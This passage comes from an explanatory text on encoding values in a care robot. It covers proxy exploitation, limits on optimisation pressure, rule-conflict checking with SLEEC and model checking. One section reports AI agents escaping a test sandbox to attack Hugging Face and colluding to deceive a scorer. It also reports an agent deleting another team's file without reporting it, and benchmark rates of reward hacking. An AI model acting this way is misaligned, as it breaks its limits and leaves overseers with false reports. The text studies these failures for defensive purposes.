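The remedy that Marklund and colleagues derive is to limit the agent's capability. They start from a mix of policies, P₀, that looked equally good before anyone knew the environment. The agent then chooses the mix that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from P₀)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. A small λ keeps the agent close to its starting mix, and a very large λ turns it back into a pure maximiser.

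In an invented example of the effect, the robot draws one of 1,000 policies at random each week. Of these, 500 do nothing, 499 give honest reminders and one falsifies the records.

| Policy | Doses recorded | True value to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Honest reminders | 7 | 7 |
| Falsify the records | 20 | −100 |

Under the paper's measure of distance, each policy's probability in the best mix is its starting probability multiplied by e^(λ × doses recorded), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

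| λ | Honest reminders | Falsified records | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 66.4% | 0.5% | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 78.5% | 2.1% | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 81.9% | 8.1% | −2.4 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | −99.9 |

A little pressure helps, because it makes honest reminders more common than doing nothing. At λ = 0.3 the robot is honest more often than at any other level in the table, but it does harm on average. A tester who watched it for five weeks would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no falsified records.

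Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' law. They prove that however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy and some level of pressure do better than the uninformed starting point, as long as some of the starting policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't identify which level to use. In practice, developers keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early.

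The paper also suggests updating the proxy while the agent works. A nurse who noticed false entries could correct the reward before the robot made them routinely. This seems sensible for a care robot, whose mistakes are mostly small and visible, but the paper doesn't prove that it prevents catastrophe.

### How often agents cheat today

Agents already exploit their tasks in ways that resemble the grid example. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

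Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

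| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of neighbouring models is doubtful because the uncertainty is large. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too big to be due to chance.

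The percentages show that capable agents find ways to pass a task's checks without doing what people meant. They don't estimate how often a care robot would cheat, because these agents are general-purpose language models working on computer tasks, built without the ethical weights, limits or logic programs described here.

Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than the older Claude Opus 5, but this does not contradict Marklund and colleagues' theorem. The theorem holds the objective fixed, whereas developers change the training as well as the capability from one model to the next. A model may also cheat rarely because the task is easy enough to do honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, another test of language-model agents, found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. For the care robot, this means testing with patients who keep refusing, because a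 robot whose patients all agree has no reason to cheat.

Testers also need a reliable way to detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The care robot's designers could do the same by leaving a simulated patient's record open to editing. If the robot changes the record, the designers will know it cheated and won't have to interpret its behaviour.

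Closing such openings can work well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to make the environment harder to exploit cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the agents worse at their tasks. Giving the robot read-only access to the records is much easier than searching for a reward that leads it to leave them alone.

### Gaps and contradictions in rules

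Rules fail in ways that software can look for. A research programme on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, or SLEEC for short, has produced a language in which lawyers, ethicists, care workers and other stakeholders can write rules that a solver can check. They first list events, such as a refusal, and measures, such as whether the patient is in danger. They then write rules that link them:

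```
when DoseRefused then PatientReminded within 30 minutes
  unless danger then NurseNotified within 2 minutes
```

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking such rules, calls the "unless" part a defeater. A defeater works like an exception in a logic program, but the rule reads almost like ordinary English, so the nurse can object that two minutes is too short without learning any logic.

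The tool checks for five kinds of fault. One is a vacuous conflict, in which a rule can never apply without causing a violation. For example, if one rule requires calling the nurse after every refusal and another forbids it, every refusal leads to a violation.

A situational conflict arises only in some circumstances, which makes it much harder to spot by reading the rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) gives an example in which a robot must open a curtain within 30 minutes but must not open it within 40. Two reasonable rules could cause a similar problem for the care robot. Suppose it must give a reminder within 30 minutes of a refusal, but must not remind a patient for 40 minutes after the patient asks for quiet. If the patient asks for quiet at 7:45 and refuses the pill at 8:00, the robot can give the reminder between 8:25 and 8:30.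 If the patient instead asks for quiet at 7:55, the ban lasts until 8:35, five minutes past the deadline for the reminder.

A rule is redundant if the other rules already imply it. For example, a rule requiring a reminder within an hour of a refused heart drug adds nothing if another rule requires one within 30 minutes of every refusal. A redundant rule does no harm at first, but it complicates later changes. If the ward relaxes the general rule to two hours, the forgotten rule about heart drugs takes effect, and somebody has to work out whether that was intended.

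To find the last two faults, the stakeholders must describe behaviour they want or fear. Rules are insufficient if the robot can follow all of them and still do something the stakeholders fear, such as giving a tenth reminder. They are too restrictive if they rule out something the stakeholders want, such as telling a nurse about a dangerous refusal the same evening.

A solver finds these faults by satisfiability checking, which means searching for a course of events that meets given conditions. To test whether a rule is redundant, the solver looks for a course of events that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If none exists, the rule is redundant. To test whether the rules are insufficient, it looks for a course of events that obeys every rule and contains ten reminders. If it finds one, the stakeholders can see how such an evening would go.

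*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that designers should resolve conflicts before checking for insufficiency or excessive restriction. In a situation where two rules conflict, no behaviour obeys all the rules, so the solver leaves the situation out of the later checks. Those checks would miss a danger that arises only in that situation, even though the real robot would still have to act.

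*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* reports nine case studies on systems such as assistive-care robots and drones that detect tree diseases. Teams that included ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers checked 233 rules and found 62 faults, about one for every four rules. This rate is high for rules written by specialists, which is a good reason to check any rule set longer than a few lines.

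The count covers only faults that a solver can detect. If nobody lists a tenth reminder as a concern, the rules pass. The solver also misses connections between events unless somebody states them, such as that a knock on the door disturbs a patient who asked for quiet. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* uses language models to suggest such connections, which non-technical stakeholders often take for granted. This should catch more conflicts, but a wrong suggestion could make the solver report a conflict that doesn't exist.

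### Proving what an agent will choose

Unlike satisfiability checking, which examines the rules, model checking examines the agent that applies them. A model checker explores every state a modelled system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied formal verification to ethical decisions in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, with unmanned aircraft as an example. Their agent has a ranking of ethical principles and knows which principles each of its plans would violate. If every plan violates something, it has to choose the plan with the least serious violations. They verified that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available, according to its beliefs.

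The care robot's original program is small enough to check by hand. After a refusal, the robot's choice depends on the facts `danger`, `reminded` and `consent`, which have eight combinations. The property "the robot never accepts a refusal when it has the fact `danger`" holds in all eight. The property "the robot always has a permitted action" fails in the two combinations with danger and no consent, the same gap that left the program without an answer set.

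The first property concerns what the robot believes. To check what happens to the patient, the designers must add a fourth fact, whether the patient really is in danger, and allow the monitor to be wrong. The four facts have 16 combinations. In two of them, the patient is in danger, the monitor reports nothing and the robot has already given a reminder, so the program permits the robot to accept a refusal. The property "The robot never accepts a refusal from a patient in danger" is therefore false.

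If the designers had modelled the monitor as perfect, a model checker would have proved the same sentence true. The proof would be correct, but the patient could still come to harm. Such a proof is most useful when the designers list its assumptions next to it, so that somebody can check them, for example by inspecting the monitor's cable.

The ranking of principles is another assumption. Dennis and colleagues show that the agent follows its ranking, but model checking can't establish that the stakeholders would have chosen that ranking.

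### What each form costs to run

An optimising agent does most of its computing before it starts work. Once it has a policy, choosing an action takes almost no time. If the care robot's state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. If each of the three actions can lead to four different states, a planner has to consider about 12.6 million transitions in each full pass through the model, and it usually makes many passes. Each additional fact doubles the work. An agent that learns by trial and error can need even more computation. Singh and colleagues used a billion steps for each training run in Craftax.

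A rule-based robot does its computing when it makes a decision, so it only has to consider the facts that hold that evening and can ignore the other million states. With three actions and five constraints, the solver has at most 15 combinations to check. There is much more to check if the rules concern whole plans. Three possible actions at each of ten moments give 59,049 plans, and 20 moments give about 3.5 billion. Modern solvers skip most of these, but they aren't guaranteed to always be fast.

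Either form can easily handle a single refused dose on cheap hardware. The difference between them matters more when the values change, because an optimising agent may have to repeat its most computationally intensive step.

### When stakeholders change their minds

Suppose the daughter decides, after talking with her parent, that autonomy deserves more weight than she gave it. When everyone's scores are simply added, the robot notifies the nurse. If the daughter raises her weight on autonomy from 0.3 to 0.49, notifying still wins, by 15.1 to 14.9. If she raises it to 0.6, accepting wins by 16 to 14. The first increase doesn't change what the robot does, but a further increase of about half that size does. The daughter should see both results before she settles on a number.

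If a weight changes, the designers only have to redo the sum for a single decision. For an agent that makes a series of choices, they have to recompute or retrain the policy, unless they kept every policy on the convex hull and can switch to the one that is best under the new weight. Switching policies doesn't work if the stakeholders change what a value means. For example, if autonomy comes to mean informing the patient, the ethical reward changes and the designers must start again.

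A new weight has no direct effect on a logic program without weak constraints. Somebody has to turn the change of heart into a rule, which is harder than typing in a number but makes people agree on what should happen. Suppose the family and the nurse decide that the robot must call after a second refusal. The designers add one constraint to the original program:

```
:- refused, reminded, not notify.
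```

When checked again, the program has no permitted action in four of the eight combinations, up from two. The old ban on notifying without danger conflicts with the new rule. If the designers limit that ban to first refusals, the number falls to three. The new one is a second refusal without danger from a patient who hasn't consented to calls. The stakeholders must now discuss this case, which they probably haven't done before.

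Editing the rules that filter a trained agent's actions may require retraining the agent, as with the ban on power pellets in Pac-Man.

Designers also need a way to discover that values have changed. Neither encoding can detect this, and a robot that still followed last year's weights perfectly would pass every test described so far. Designers could ask the stakeholders again every few months, or whenever a new patient moves in.

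### From symptom to repair

Designers first learn of most of these mistakes when somebody complains about what the robot did. The same complaint can have several causes, so a designer should test for the cause before making a repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises but patients are no better off | The agent is exploiting a proxy | Plant a detectable shortcut, and compare the score with a separate check on patients | Close the opening, limit the optimisation, or correct the reward |
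| The robot breaks a norm when there is a lot to gain | The weight is too small for a situation the model left out | Compare the gain from each violation with its penalty, including mild violations | Recalculate the weight, or use a constraint |
| The robot hardly does anything | The weight is too large, or the rules are too restrictive | Lower the weight in a simulation, or check whether the rules permit the behaviour people want | Use a smaller weight, or add an exception |
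| The averages are good but a few evenings go very badly | The objective judges only averages | Look at the worst tenth of episodes | Set a limit for each episode |
| The solver finds no permitted action | Two or more rules conflict | Remove one rule at a time until an action appears | Add an exception, a priority or a fallback |
| The robot does something bad without breaking a rule | The rules are insufficient | Describe the behaviour as a concern and check the rules against it | Add a rule, then check for new conflicts |
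| Removing a rule changes nothing | The rule is redundant | Search for behaviour that breaks only that rule | Delete it, or record why it should stay |
| The rules are right but the action is wrong | A fact is missing or false | Withhold each fact in turn, as if a sensor had failed | Require positive evidence of safety |
| The robot does what people agreed, and they object | Their values have changed, or the encoding never captured them | Ask them to judge a few evenings again | Change the weights and retrain, or edit the rules and repeat the check |
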